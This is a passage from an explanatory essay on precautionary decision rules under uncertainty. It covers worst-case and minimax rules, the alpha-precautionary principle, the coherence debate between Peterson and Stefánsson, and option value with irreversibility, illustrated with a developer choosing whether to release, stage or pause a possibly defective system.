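The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived a rule of this kind from axioms about preferences in 1989. One of their aims was to explain the Ellsberg paradox, according to *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015). In the paradox, urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 blue ones, while urn B holds 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people who can win $100 by drawing a red ball choose urn A, and they choose it again if the prize is for a blue ball. No single probability justifies both choices, because red and blue would each need a chance below one half in urn B. A range of probabilities can justify both. If the chance of red in urn B could be anything from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour is worth $40 in the worst case, compared with $50 for urn A.

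Someone still has to decide how wide the range should be. One method that Watson and Holmes describe starts with a best guess $\pi_0$ and allows a share $\varepsilon$ of error:

$$\pi=(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0+\varepsilon\, q$$

Here $q$ can be any distribution from a set of alternatives. Suppose the best guess is 1 in 10,000 and $q$ could be anything, including certainty that the system is defective. The highest probability of a defect is then roughly 1 in 10,000 plus $\varepsilon$. The developer stages the release if $\varepsilon$ is above about 1 in 4,300 and pauses if it is above 0.69%. A developer who allows for 1% error therefore pauses, however low the best guess is.

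To avoid this, statisticians usually restrict the alternatives. If the worst alternative is a 5% chance of a defect, allowing for 1% error puts the top of the range at about 6 in 10,000, and the developer stages the release. This is the calculation Ord and colleagues used for flawed safety arguments, with the chance of disaster given a flaw set at its worst credible value. That value is hard to observe in both cases.

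### Mixing the worst case with the best

Gamma-minimax takes no account of how good the best case is. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, a lawyer's proposal for regulators, offers a compromise called the α-precautionary principle. If $H_W$ is the harm from an option in the worst case and $H_B$ the harm in the best case, the regulator treats the option as costing

$$\alpha H_W+(1-\alpha)H_B$$

The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0 for a complete optimist to 1 for someone who looks only at the worst case. Over the team's range, the weighted loss is $5\alpha+(1-\alpha)=1+4\alpha$ for release, $3.1+0.4\alpha$ for staging, and 10 for the pause at any weight. Release and staging are equal when $3.6\alpha=2.1$, or $\alpha\approx0.58$. A developer chooses staging if their $\alpha$ is above that value and release if it is below.

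Farber likes the rule partly because officials can apply it by answering three questions: what is the best outcome plausible enough to consider, what is the worst, and how optimistic should they be in weighing the two? Politicians and the public can debate the answers, whereas experts may hide the same value judgments in technical analysis. A central oversight agency could publish a standard weighting and ask other agencies to explain any departure from it.

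The rule supports different policies for nanotechnology and climate change. With nanotechnology, Farber sees very large possible benefits as well as unknown hazards, so he would limit public exposure and pay for safety research without holding back development. With climate change, he thinks even optimists should support expensive precautions. He assumes that the worst case is the collapse of the world economy, a loss of $1,000 trillion, and that the best case is a gain of $1 trillion from warming. Even with a weight of only 0.01 on the worst case, doing nothing costs about $9 trillion.

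That last figure depends heavily on the weight chosen. Lowering the weight from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the cost of doing nothing from $9 trillion to $1 billion. An official therefore needs a reason for choosing one small weight over another, and the obvious reason is how likely the collapse is. Farber quotes the economist Nicholas Stern, who allows that a hunch about which probabilities are more plausible may influence the weight.

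In the developer's case, the weight works as a probability. Expected loss is linear in $p$, so putting a weight of 0.58 on the worst case is the same as picking a $p$ of 1 in 3,000 from within the range. If the developer applies the rule to the outcomes themselves, without a range for $p$, the losses are $10{,}000\alpha$ for release, $3+1{,}000\alpha$ for staging and 10 for the pause, which are the expected losses from the original table with $\alpha$ in place of $p$. A weight of 0.01, which Farber calls highly optimistic, then leads to a pause, just as a 1% chance of a defect would. The three questions are a good way to get officials to state their assumptions, but officials still have to judge how likely the worst case is.

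### The least favourable prior

Minimax loss also has an implicit probability, because Wald showed that a minimax choice is usually also the expected-loss choice under a least favourable prior. This result can be explained with a game in which the developer chooses an action and an imaginary opponent, Nature, chooses $p$ to make the expected loss as large as possible. If Nature moves first, the developer sees $p$ and picks the action with the lowest expected loss, which is the smallest of $10{,}000p$, $3+1{,}000p$ and 10. This minimum rises with $p$ until it reaches 10 at 0.7% and then stays there. The least favourable priors therefore start at 0.7%, because from there on a developer who knows the probability faces the largest expected loss that Nature can impose.

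If the developer moves first, Nature will answer any action with its worst scenario, so the developer pauses and loses 10. The loss is 10 whichever side moves first, so neither could do better by changing only its own move. Pausing is therefore a best reply to Nature's choice of $p$, which means it minimizes expected loss under that prior.

The order of moves can matter, however, when the developer has only a few plain actions, as it does slightly for regret. The expected regrets are $9{,}990p$ for release, $3+990p$ for staging and $10-10p$ for the pause. If Nature moves first, it sets $p$ at 0.7%, where staging and the pause tie at 9.93. A developer who moves first and has to pick a plain action can't get the largest regret below 10, but a lottery between staging and the pause lowers it to 9.93. John von Neumann proved that, with finitely many actions and scenarios, the order of moves never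 matters if lotteries are allowed.

The team's range limits $p$ to between 1 and 5 in 10,000, and the worst case is 5 in 10,000. The Gamma-minimax developer therefore acts like someone who is sure that the chance of a defect is 5 in 10,000.

Lim and Park use this connection to test a worst-case choice by working out which prior would justify it and asking whether a reasonable person could hold that prior. The prior comes from the losses, not from evidence about the system. If pausing caused a loss of 100 instead of 10, a developer who follows minimax loss would still pause, but the least favourable priors would start at 9.7% instead of 0.7%, even though the system is equally safe. For this reason, Watson and Holmes complain that minimax is extremely pessimistic whatever the evidence.

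### If pausing could cost 12,000

Assuming the worst about every option doesn't guarantee a cautious choice. Suppose the developer again assumes that an emergency the system would have averted could happen during the pause, this time with a loss of 12,000, and counts a defect that staging misses as a separate scenario.

| Action | Safe | Defect, caught by staging | Defect, missed by staging | Safe, emergency during a pause | Worst loss |
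|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Stage | 3 | 3 | 10,003 | 3 | 10,003 |
| Pause | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12,000 | 12,000 |

A developer who follows minimax loss now releases to everyone. It makes no difference if the emergency has a chance of one in a trillion and the defect a chance of one in ten, in which case release has an expected loss of 1,000 and the pause one of about 10. (If the developer averages over whether staging catches the defect, staging has a worst loss of 1,003 and wins. The pause loses either way.)

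Minimax regret does only a little better. The largest regrets are 9,997 for release, 9,993 for staging and 12,000 for the pause, so the developer chooses staging over release by a margin of only 4. Gamma-minimax is much less sensitive to the new scenario because it weights the emergency by its highest credible probability.

Clarke (2015), in *Climate policy decisions under uncertainty*, finds the same weakness when the rule is applied to climate policy. Cutting emissions costs $C$, and severe warming causes a loss of $L$. The cuts may prevent the warming, turn out to be unnecessary, or fail. If they fail, the world loses $C+L$, rather than the $L$ it would have lost without them. A planner who follows minimax loss therefore never cuts emissions if there is even a remote possibility that the cuts will fail.

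Clarke prefers minimax regret. The largest regret from cutting emissions is $C$, the wasted cost, and the largest regret from not cutting them is $L-C$. The planner should therefore cut emissions if

$$L>2C$$

This rule of thumb looks sensible, but it also implies a probability of one half. Under the expected-loss rule, the planner should cut emissions if $C$ is less than $L$ times the chance that the cuts are both needed and effective. The two conditions are the same when that chance is one half. If the planner thinks it is only 1%, $L$ has to be more than 100 times $C$ for the expected-loss rule to justify the cuts.

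### Conditions for reasoning from the worst case

The best-known defenders of worst-case reasoning restrict it to special circumstances. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that people choosing principles for their society without knowing their place in it should make the worst place as good as possible, which is the maximin form of minimax loss. He thought this rule was reasonable when people have little basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. He did not think it was a good rule for choices in general.

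The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's conditions to environmental policy in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He added that the outcomes considered must be realistic, so his version also needs a standard for what counts as possible.

In 1975, the economist John Harsanyi attacked Rawls's use of the rule with an example. Someone living in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, which has a very small chance of crashing. Under minimax loss, this person has to take the dull job, no matter how safe flying is or how good the other job is.

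Harsanyi's case is decisive against minimax loss as a rule for everyday life, but much weaker against the restricted version. Two of Rawls's conditions fail in it, because airlines' long safety records give the traveller a good basis for estimating the chance of a crash, and the traveller cares a great deal about getting the better job. So neither Rawls nor Gardiner would recommend staying in New York on these grounds.

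Under these restrictions, however, maximin seldom gives different advice from the expected-loss rule. If people care little about the extra gains and could hardly accept the disaster, caution gives up little compared with the loss it prevents, so the action threshold is very low and the expected-loss rule recommends caution at almost any probability. Between release and the pause, for example, the two rules disagree only when the chance of a defect is below 1 in 1,000. The developer would therefore be justified in ignoring probabilities only if they could not say even that the chance is below 1 in 1,000. A developer who trusts the team's range can say that, but one who has built something unfamiliar and has no usable estimate may not be able to. In that case, Rawls's conditions support a pause.

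They stop supporting the pause if the list includes the emergency with a loss of 12,000, because the pause then has an outcome at least as hard to accept as the one it prevents. Gardiner could exclude the emergency as unrealistic, but the decision would then depend entirely on that judgment, and a critic could ask why the hidden defect is any more realistic.

Sunstein, a critic of strong precaution, also makes an exception for the worst disasters. Farber notes that Sunstein has proposed several increasingly strict versions of a "catastrophic harm precautionary principle". In the mildest, regulators consider the expected value of catastrophic risks even when the worst outcome is very unlikely. In stricter versions, they also count the social disruption that follows a catastrophe and pay extra for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance. These versions all fit the expected-loss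 rule, with a larger loss or some risk aversion. Only the strictest version is a worst-case rule. Under it, regulators would eliminate the worst scenario when nobody can assign probabilities, provided the cost is not too high. Deciding whether the cost is too high requires comparing it with the loss and, at least roughly, with the chance of suffering that loss.

### Is a precautionary decision rule coherent?

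The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle cannot be a decision rule. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) sets out his argument and replies to it. Peterson began with a weak rule he thought every supporter of the principle should accept. Under this rule, if two actions could lead to equally bad disasters and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, people should prefer the other, provided the chances are not negligible.

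Peterson proved that this weak rule and three general conditions on preferences cannot all hold together. The first condition is that people should be able to rank all their options consistently. The second is that they should not prefer one action to another that does at least as well in every scenario. The third, which Peterson called the Archimedean condition, is that some change in the chance of a disaster should exactly balance a change in the chances of ordinary outcomes. Boyer-Kassem illustrates the third condition with a gamble that has a 25% chance each of +10, +5, −5 and −10. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 makes the gamble worse, and moving ten points from −10 to −5 exactly offsets this.

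Stefánsson later proved a stronger result, which assumes only that the ranking is consistent and that a large enough benefit can sometimes outweigh some increase in the chance of disaster. Suppose a system receives ten upgrades. Each adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a disaster with a loss of 10,000 and brings a benefit of 2, which is more than the added expected loss of 1. Each version is therefore better than the one before, so the version with ten upgrades is better than the original. But if "sufficiently more likely" means an increase of at least 1 in 1,000, the precautionary rule implies the opposite, that the original is better than the version with ten upgrades, so the ranking contradicts itself.

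A supporter could instead set a limit on the chance of disaster and reject any option above it in favour of one within it. This allows a consistent ranking, but Stefánsson proved that it violates another condition. If one option is at least as good as another in every part, and the parts don't affect each other, it should be at least as good overall. Someone who prefers living in Boston to living in Miami in every season should prefer Boston for the whole year. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at 1 in 1,000 and considers two unrelated products, each with large benefits and a 6 in 10,000 chance of disaster. Each is acceptable alone, but together they exceed the limit. To apply the rule safely, the regulator would have to consider together all the products that anyone will ever submit.

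Boyer-Kassem's most concrete objection uses the example of a leaking nuclear reactor. A repair team can take one of two actions, either of which might kill them. The first would kill them in one scenario, which has a 10% chance, and the second would kill them in eight different scenarios, each with a 4% chance. The second action is more dangerous, since its total chance of death is 32%. Peterson's weak rule still favours it, because the rule compares only the most likely fatal scenario for each action, 10% against 4%. Boyer-Kassem concludes that supporters of precaution do not have to accept that rule.

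Stefánsson answers that the eight scenarios have the same outcomes and should count as one, and that the rule applies only where each option has a single possible disaster. He adds that even under Savage's theory, the recommended choice can depend on how people divide up the scenarios. His answer resolves the reactor case, but it leaves the rule covering fewer cases than Peterson claimed.

Their disagreement about trade-offs is more important. Boyer-Kassem thinks the Archimedean condition contradicts the idea behind precaution, which is that some outcomes are so bad that even an enormous benefit can't make up for them. That would explain why the two conflict. Stefánsson replies that his weaker condition doesn't require an exact balance between disasters and ordinary goods, or even a common scale for measuring them. It requires only that some very large benefit be worth some small added risk.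 He points out that most people support research on artificial intelligence despite warnings of catastrophe, because they expect benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and better diagnoses. Their support doesn't show that they are right to accept such trade-offs. But refusing them all would mean giving up any benefit, however large, to avoid any non-negligible increase in risk, and few supporters of precaution want to go that far.

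Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's argument assumes a known list of outcomes. Some of the cases that matter most had no such list, such as the damage that refrigerant gases did to the ozone layer. Stefánsson grants this, but replied in 2018 that nobody had a plausible and precise rule for such cases, precautionary or otherwise. (Dominitz and Manski's residual scenario is a later attempt at one.)

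Peterson's argument therefore doesn't prove that all precautionary rules are incoherent, but together with Stefánsson's results it shows what such rules must give up. Gamma-minimax avoids the circle because it ranks every action by a single number, with lower numbers always better. The tradeoff is that a large enough benefit can outweigh a sufficiently higher chance of disaster. Gamma-minimax can also give bad results when people make decisions separately. Suppose bets on red and on blue from urn B cost $45 each. Each is worth $40 in the worst case, so a Gamma-minimax gambler who considers them separately refuses both, even though together they cost $90 and pay $100 for certain.

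Another response is to stop treating precaution as a decision rule. Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, accepts Peterson's conclusion and argues that precaution is mainly about robustness. On this view, a government that allows a hazard has been cautious enough if several models built in different ways all indicate that it is negligible. One favourable model is not enough, even if it is the best available.

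Sprenger uses the Sumatran rhino to show how expected-utility comparisons can go wrong. In the 1980s, conservation scientists compared ways of saving the species this way, using experts' probability estimates. Captive breeding came out best, and policymakers adopted it, with disastrous results. Captive populations are especially vulnerable to demographic accidents, so the choice depended heavily on a probability that the experts could easily underestimate. A later team reanalysed the problem with a method called info-gap, which involves setting a minimum level of performance and choosing the option that would still reach that level despite the largest error in the best estimates.

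Under this method, the developer chooses the largest expected loss it will tolerate. With a best estimate of 1 in 10,000 and a tolerance of 4, release is acceptable until $p$ reaches 4 in 10,000, staging is acceptable until $p$ reaches 10 in 10,000, and the pause is never acceptable. The developer therefore stages, because staging remains acceptable over the widest range. With a tolerance of 2, only release qualifies. With a tolerance of 10 or more, the developer pauses, because the pause is acceptable whatever $p$ is. The developer has to decide how much loss is tolerable instead of how wide the range should be, which is an improvement only if it finds that easier.

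### When doing nothing is the only minimax policy

Worst-case rules can also lead policymakers to ignore good evidence. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) studies officials who adjust one or more policy instruments to bring several outcomes to their targets. Its main example is a central bank that changes its interest rate to influence inflation and unemployment but has only noisy estimates of what a change will do. "Doing nothing" means keeping the current policy, whatever the estimates show.

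Suppose there are two outcomes, each 1 unit away from its target, and a change of size $a$ moves them by $a\theta_1$ and $a\theta_2$. The loss is

$$(1-a\theta_1)^2+(1-a\theta_2)^2$$

If the bank does nothing, the loss is always 2. If the change moves the two outcomes by equal amounts in opposite directions, so that $\theta_2=-\theta_1$, the loss is $2+2a^2\theta_1^2$, and any action increases it. Because noisy data can't rule this case out, any policy that responds to the data has a worst-case expected loss above 2, so doing nothing is the only minimax policy.

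The theorem requires at least two targets, data that could look the same under any of the possible effects, and a set of possible effects that includes every sufficiently small effect. If there are also at least two instruments, doing nothing is the only minimax-regret policy. With one target and one instrument, other policies can match its guarantee, but even a slight possible bias in the estimates makes doing nothing the only minimax choice.

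Montiel Olea and colleagues don't recommend doing nothing. Nor do they recommend the usual practice of treating the estimates as exact. With one target and an estimated effect of $X$, that practice leads to a change of $1/X$, which becomes enormous when $X$ is close to zero. They prefer a dampened rule,

$$a=\frac{X}{X^2+\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard error of the estimate. If $\sigma$ is 1 and $X$ is 0.1, the usual practice calls for a change of 10 and the dampened rule for about 0.1. If $X$ is 5, they call for nearly the same change, 0.20 and 0.19. With a single instrument, the dampened rule's expected loss is at most about 10.4% higher than that of doing nothing, even in the worst case. When the estimates are precise and the instrument suits the targets, its loss is close to zero. A policymaker who insisted on the best possible guarantee would give up all of that to avoid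 a risk of doing about 10% worse.

The policy that wins here does so because its loss is the same in every scenario. The pause in the developer's original table has the same advantage, with a loss of 10 whether or not the system is defective. But keeping the current policy isn't always the precaution. For a company that already sends every update to all its users, doing nothing would mean another full release, with a loss that varies from 0 to 10,000. The theorem therefore doesn't justify that company continuing as before.

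### Whether a worst-case plan survives the data

A plan can have the best worst-case guarantee when people adopt it and still be hard to follow once the results are in. Lim and Park give the example of a trial that assigns patients to one of two treatments by coin toss. The old treatment succeeds for 550 of 1,000 patients and the new one for 99 of 100. Almost anyone would choose the new treatment. The minimax-regret plan instead scores each treatment by its number of successes minus half its number of patients. The old treatment scores 50 and the new one 49, so the plan keeps the old one.

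The problem with the plan is that every prior that justifies it, including the least favourable prior, assumes the success rates differ by exactly 2.3 percentage points, in one direction or the other. The trial found a difference of 44 points, with a standard error of about 2. The old treatment would seem the right choice only to someone who still believed the difference was tiny despite this overwhelming evidence.

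The example is extreme, since a coin would almost never assign patients so unevenly, but Lim and Park also found milder cases in a real experiment. Researchers in Saudi Arabia told some men how many other men supported women working outside the home, then offered every man the chance to sign his wife up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who got the information signed up, compared with 1 of the 16 who didn't. The informed group scores −8 and the other group −7, so the minimax-regret plan would withhold the information, mainly because more men had received it and most men in both groups declined. In 18 subgroups, the plan withheld the information although a conventional test favoured giving it, but in 16 of these the test favoured it only at the looser 10% significance level. More often, the plan gave the information where the test did not favour giving it.

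Lim and Park describe the kind of plan that avoids this problem. Let $z$ be the data, $\mu$ the decision maker's view of how likely each possible set of data is, and $Q_z$ the set of beliefs that the decision maker will consider after seeing $z$. The decision maker chooses the plan $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\max_{\pi\in Q_z}\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[L(\delta(z),s)\big]\Big]$$

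The worst case is now inside the average over the data instead of outside it. Each possible result contributes its own term, so the action the plan chooses for a result is still best after that result arrives. Regret has a similar version. $Q_z$ could come from a confidence interval, and in the treatment example the regret version then picks the treatment with the higher success rate. The decision maker gives up the original guarantee over every possible state of the world and has to say in advance which beliefs each result would leave open.

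Ordinary minimax loss leaves every probability from 0 to 1 open. Suppose the developer's system passes a test that catches 90% of defects. After the developer updates each probability, the set still contains every probability from 0 to 1, so the developer keeps pausing however many tests the system passes. If the developer starts with the team's range instead, one clean test lowers it to between about 1 and 5 in 100,000, and the worst expected loss from release falls from 5 to 0.5. The loss from staging is still at least 3, so the developer now releases the system.

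## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting to learn

A clean test can change the developer's best choice, so it may be worth delaying the release until the test is finished. The comparisons so far leave this out because in them the developer decides once, using only what is known today.

If the chance of a defect is 1 in 2,000 and staging is not an option, release has an expected loss of 5 and the pause a loss of 10, so release is the better choice. With a perfect test, which finds every defect and never raises a false alarm, the developer releases a safe system and loses nothing, or pauses a defective one and loses 10. The expected loss with the test is 10/2,000, or 0.005, so the test is worth up to 5 − 0.005 = 4.995.

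A short delay that caused a loss of 2 and left time for the test would have a total expected loss of 2.005, less than half that of releasing at once. At these odds, a brief pause for testing is justified even though the full pause would lose too much.

Decision theorists call the 4.995 the value of information. It is the smallest expected loss without the information, minus the expected loss of someone who chooses after seeing it:

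$$\min_a \mathbb{E}\big[L(a,s)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a L(a,s)\big]$$

The perfect test can't be worth more than 10 to the developer, who can always pause without testing and lose only 10. It is worth about 1 when the chance of a defect is 1 in 10,000 and 9.99 at 1 in 1,000, where releasing and pausing have the same expected loss. Above that point its value slowly falls, because the test becomes less likely to change the developer's decision to pause.

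### Paying for the choice that an action destroys

The classic version of this argument is about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in a parallel paper the same year, showed that an irreversible action should meet a higher standard than a reversible one. Its benefits must exceed its ordinary costs plus the value of the choice it eliminates.

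Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, sets out the model with a forest and two periods. Clearing the forest has a net benefit of $B_0$ in the first period. At the start of the second, the owner learns which of two scenarios is true. With probability $p$, cleared land is worse than forest, and its net benefit $B_x$ is negative. Otherwise, its net benefit $B_y$ is positive. The average of the two is positive. Society discounts the future at rate $r$.

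If the owner could put the forest back, the first decision would depend only on $B_0$, since any mistake would last for one period. If clearing is permanent, the owner should clear now only if

$$B_0+\frac{pB_x}{1+r}>0$$

Because $B_x$ is negative, this test is stricter than $B_0>0$. The extra benefit needed to justify clearing, $-pB_x/(1+r)$, is the option value of leaving the forest standing. The good scenario does not appear in the condition because the owner would have cleared land in that scenario either way.

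An invented example, with no discounting, shows the effect. Clearing a forest brings 20 at once, and later either another 100 (80% chance) or a loss of 150 (20% chance). Clearing now is worth 20 + 80 − 30 = 70 on average and never clearing is worth nothing, so clearing is better if those are the only choices. But an owner who waits can clear the forest only if the news is good. Waiting forgoes the 20 but is worth 80% of 100, or 80, which is more than 70. The option value is the expected loss of 30 that waiting avoids, and it exceeds the immediate gain of 20.

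The owner in this example doesn't mind risk and thinks the forest will probably turn out not to matter. The argument requires only uncertainty, an irreversible action, and the prospect of learning more.

Analysts can easily miss option value by replacing an uncertain future with its average. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done this. For the forest, such an analyst would value second-period clearing at 80 − 30 = 50 and conclude that waiting was worth 50. Waiting is actually worth 80, because the owner won't clear after bad news, and the difference of 30 is again the option value.

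Option value has more than one meaning in economics. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck used the term for what a firm gains from being able to postpone an investment, and Fisher argued that this was formally the same as his and Arrow's concept. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the two. Arrow and Fisher's version, often called quasi-option value, is the value of learning to someone who has preserved the forest. Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of preserving it. In the example, learning is worth 30 to an owner who has waited, but being able to wait improves the owner's position only from 70 to 80, because waiting also gives up the immediate 20. An analyst who added the full 30 to the case for waiting without subtracting the 20 would wait too often.

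Discounting can greatly reduce an option value when the harm is remote. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, calculates that a benefit of $100 fifty years from now is worth about $37 today at a discount rate of 2%, but only $14 at 4%. If the two rates are equally likely, the average present value is about $26, which is equivalent to discounting at about 2.8%. Uncertainty about the rate therefore makes distant harm count for more than it would at the average rate of 3%.

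### When a delay is worth its price

Delay normally has no value if nothing is learned during it. If waiting adds a loss of 2 and the developer learns nothing, the chance of a defect is still 1 in 2,000 and release is still the better choice, but the total expected loss is 7 instead of 5. The OECD likewise treats the opportunity to learn as a necessary element of quasi-option value, along with uncertainty and irreversibility. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, points out that delay can still be worthwhile without learning if the action itself will become more beneficial later. For example, a developer who expects a better safeguard next month has a reason to wait even if nobody learns anything about the defect in the meantime.

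The information must also be able to change the decision. Pausing becomes better than releasing when the chance of a defect reaches 1 in 1,000, so a warning has to roughly double the developer's odds of a defect to have any effect. If a test raises an alert for 60% of defective systems and 40% of safe ones, an alert would raise the chance of a defect only to about 1 in 1,330, and the developer would still release. The test is therefore worthless for this decision, even though its results carry some information. The automated check described earlier also detects 60% of defective systems but gives false alarms for only 5% of safe ones, and it would be worth about 2.5.

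Finally, the information has to arrive before the harm. Imagine that the developer could release at once, run the perfect test while people were using the system, and withdraw it at a cost of 10 if the test found a defect. If no disaster could happen before the result, this would have an expected loss of 0.005 without any delay, and waiting would be a waste. If every disaster happened on the first day, the test would come too late to help. The delay that costs 2 is the better plan only if more than about 40% of disasters would happen before the result came in. (Some dangers also show up only in use, so waiting can't reveal them.)

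Waiting can also have less visible drawbacks. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* warns that delay often gradually reduces the total benefit of an action and sometimes eliminates the chance to act. If an epidemic will be over in a year, waiting for the results of a two-year trial of a medicine means losing the chance to use it in that epidemic.

### Why the prospect of learning can reduce caution

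When an act is all-or-nothing and nobody can undo it, people who expect to learn more should be at least as careful now as people who expect to learn less. This does not always hold for other kinds of choices. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) compares two decision makers who face the same uncertainty today, one of whom will get better information before the next decision. If the one who will learn less should refuse the irreversible act, so should the one who will learn more.

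However, many decisions are a matter of degree, such as how much farmland to pave or how much carbon dioxide to emit. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need changing when people can choose any level of development rather than only all or none.

Epstein gave a general condition for such cases. It concerns how much a little more of today's action will be worth, given what the decision maker comes to believe later. Better information spreads those later beliefs out, because people end up closer to certainty in one direction or the other. If that spreading raises the average worth of a little more of the action, people who expect to learn should do more of it today. If the spreading lowers the average, they should do less. If it can do either, better information may push the decision in either direction. (In mathematical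 terms, the question is whether the marginal value of the action is a convex or a concave function of the probabilities.)

In one of his models, a planner can turn farms into highways but not highways into farms. If an acre is equally likely to be worth 10 more as farmland than as road or 10 less, a planner who will learn nothing expects no later gain from leaving it unpaved. A planner who will learn which is true can farm the acre in the first case and pave it in the second, for an average gain of 5 over having already paved it. The prospect of learning therefore favours paving less now.

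Epstein's model of household saving can give the opposite answer. A household that will soon know more about investment returns has a reason to spend less today and keep its options open, since it can't recover money it has spent. But the same information will help it invest well and be better off later, which is a reason to spend more today. Epstein used the same kind of utility formula as Weitzman, in which $\alpha$ measures risk aversion. The prospect of better information increases saving when $\alpha$ is below 1, reduces it when $\alpha$ is above 1, and makes no difference when $\alpha$ is exactly 1.

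Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found a similar conflict in pollution problems. They modelled a society that consumes a product that may be toxic. Part of what people consume in the first period remains in the environment, and damage in the second period is proportional to the accumulated total. Scientists may report on the toxicity before people decide how much to consume in the second period. Gollier and colleagues asked whether a society that expects better science should consume less now than one that faces the same risk but expects to learn less.

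Better science has two opposing effects. It lets people match later consumption to the real danger, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back now. But it also makes later consumption depend on the news. Seen from today, the future is therefore more variable, and cautious people prepare for a more variable future by holding back. Whether they hold back more on balance depends on the shape of $v$, the utility of consumption in the second period:

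$$A=-\frac{v''}{v'},\qquad P=-\frac{v'''}{v''}$$

$A$ is absolute risk aversion. $P$ is absolute prudence, a measure of how strongly future risk makes people save. Better science calls for more caution now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion, or $P>2A$. With constant relative risk aversion, $A=\alpha/c$ and $P=(\alpha+1)/c$ at consumption $c$, so the condition becomes $\alpha+1>2\alpha$, or

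$$\alpha<1$$

This is a demanding condition. Someone with an $\alpha$ of 1 is indifferent to a coin toss that would either double or halve everything they consume, and someone with a lower $\alpha$ would accept it. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 100, and a figure of around 30 would be needed to explain why shares have returned so much more than safe assets. They also suggest that several climate models found that learning hardly affected the best policy because the modellers had assumed an $\alpha$ of 1, at which the two effects cancel.

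So far, the model allows people to remove as much of the pollutant as they like later. When Gollier and colleagues added a rule that the stock can't fall faster than it naturally decays, irreversibility became a separate reason to consume less at first. In a simulation with $\alpha$ at 0.5, they compared a society that would learn nothing with one whose scientists would revise the estimated odds of mild versus severe damage from even to 70–30. Better science cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the rule and from 10 to less than 2 with it. With $\alpha$ at 2, better science increased consumption without the rule, but sometimes increased and sometimes reduced it with the rule.

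Risk-averse people may still have reason to take strong precautions. The result compares a society that will learn more with one that will learn less, and both may cut consumption sharply because of the danger. But it does make it harder to combine Weitzman's dismal theorem with arguments about learning. The theorem assumes an $\alpha$ above 1, and in this model, people with such preferences can't assume that better future science strengthens the case for early cuts unless the irreversibility is severe enough to outweigh the other effects.

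The $P>2A$ result holds for a common family of utility functions, for small risks, and for risks with only two possible severities. Gollier and colleagues proved that, outside those cases, attitude to risk isn't enough to settle the question, because the answer also depends on the risk itself.

Economists disagree on how widely the simpler argument from irreversibility applies. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, propose a more general definition of the effect and present results suggesting it holds more widely than most people recognise. Gollier and Treich, in *Option Value and Precaution*, accept the effect but think it gives precaution a weak economic basis, because other effects can work against it. The disagreement matters for emissions, which accumulate and can be cut by any amount. It matters much less for the developer's choice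 between release and the pause, because that choice is all-or-nothing and the loss figures already measure how bad each outcome is.

### Precautions that nobody can undo

The argument for keeping options open also applies to precautions. Pindyck describes two kinds of irreversibility that work in opposite directions. If a government makes power companies install smoke scrubbers, the companies cannot recover the money if acid rain turns out to be harmless. That is a reason to wait, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores it, so it overstates the case for the policy. But damage to lakes and forests may also be permanent, which is a reason to act now, and ignoring that makes the same analysis undervalue the policy.

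Whether to install the scrubbers now or wait for research can depend on how much permanent damage would occur in the meantime. Suppose the scrubbers cost 100 and there is a one-half chance that acid rain is serious. If it is, installing them now will prevent permanent damage of 250, and otherwise they will prevent nothing. The expected gain from installing them now is 125 − 100 = 25. Research will show in a year whether acid rain is serious. If 20 of the damage would occur during that year, a government that waits has a one-half chance of gaining 250 − 20 − 100 = 130, an expected gain of 65, so it should wait. If 120 of the damage would occur during the year, the expected gain from waiting is only 15, so the government should act now. The two options have the same expected gain when the year's damage is 100.

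Pindyck adds that both effects grow with the amount of uncertainty and how quickly people resolve it. Great uncertainty alone is therefore not an argument for or against the precaution.

Gollier and colleagues cite climate models in which irreversibility, contrary to expectation, weakens the case for early precaution. Alistair and David Ulph found that it could justify higher emissions now, even in what they called a textbook model of global warming. In Charles Kolstad's model, the emission controls are hard to reverse because people can't quickly scale them back, which makes early precaution less attractive. Gollier and colleagues also noted that the irreversibility of emissions would constrain people only if they wanted to emit a negative amount of greenhouse gas, and doubted that they ever would. They made that judgment in 2000, and many climate plans have since come to rely on removing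 carbon dioxide from the air.

The permanent losses from a precaution can include lives as well as money. If a regulator withholds a useful medicine for two years, approving it later doesn't help the patients who died while waiting.

Rules may also be hard to repeal. Officials may fear blame for lifting a ban, and firms that profit from it may lobby to keep it. In the earlier example, a delay costs the developer 2 and allows a perfect test worth 4.995. If a temporary ban has a 1% chance of becoming permanent and forgoing benefits of 500, its expected cost rises by 5 to about 7, which is more than the test is worth. A ban that expires automatically would reduce this problem, as long as officials don't keep renewing it out of habit.

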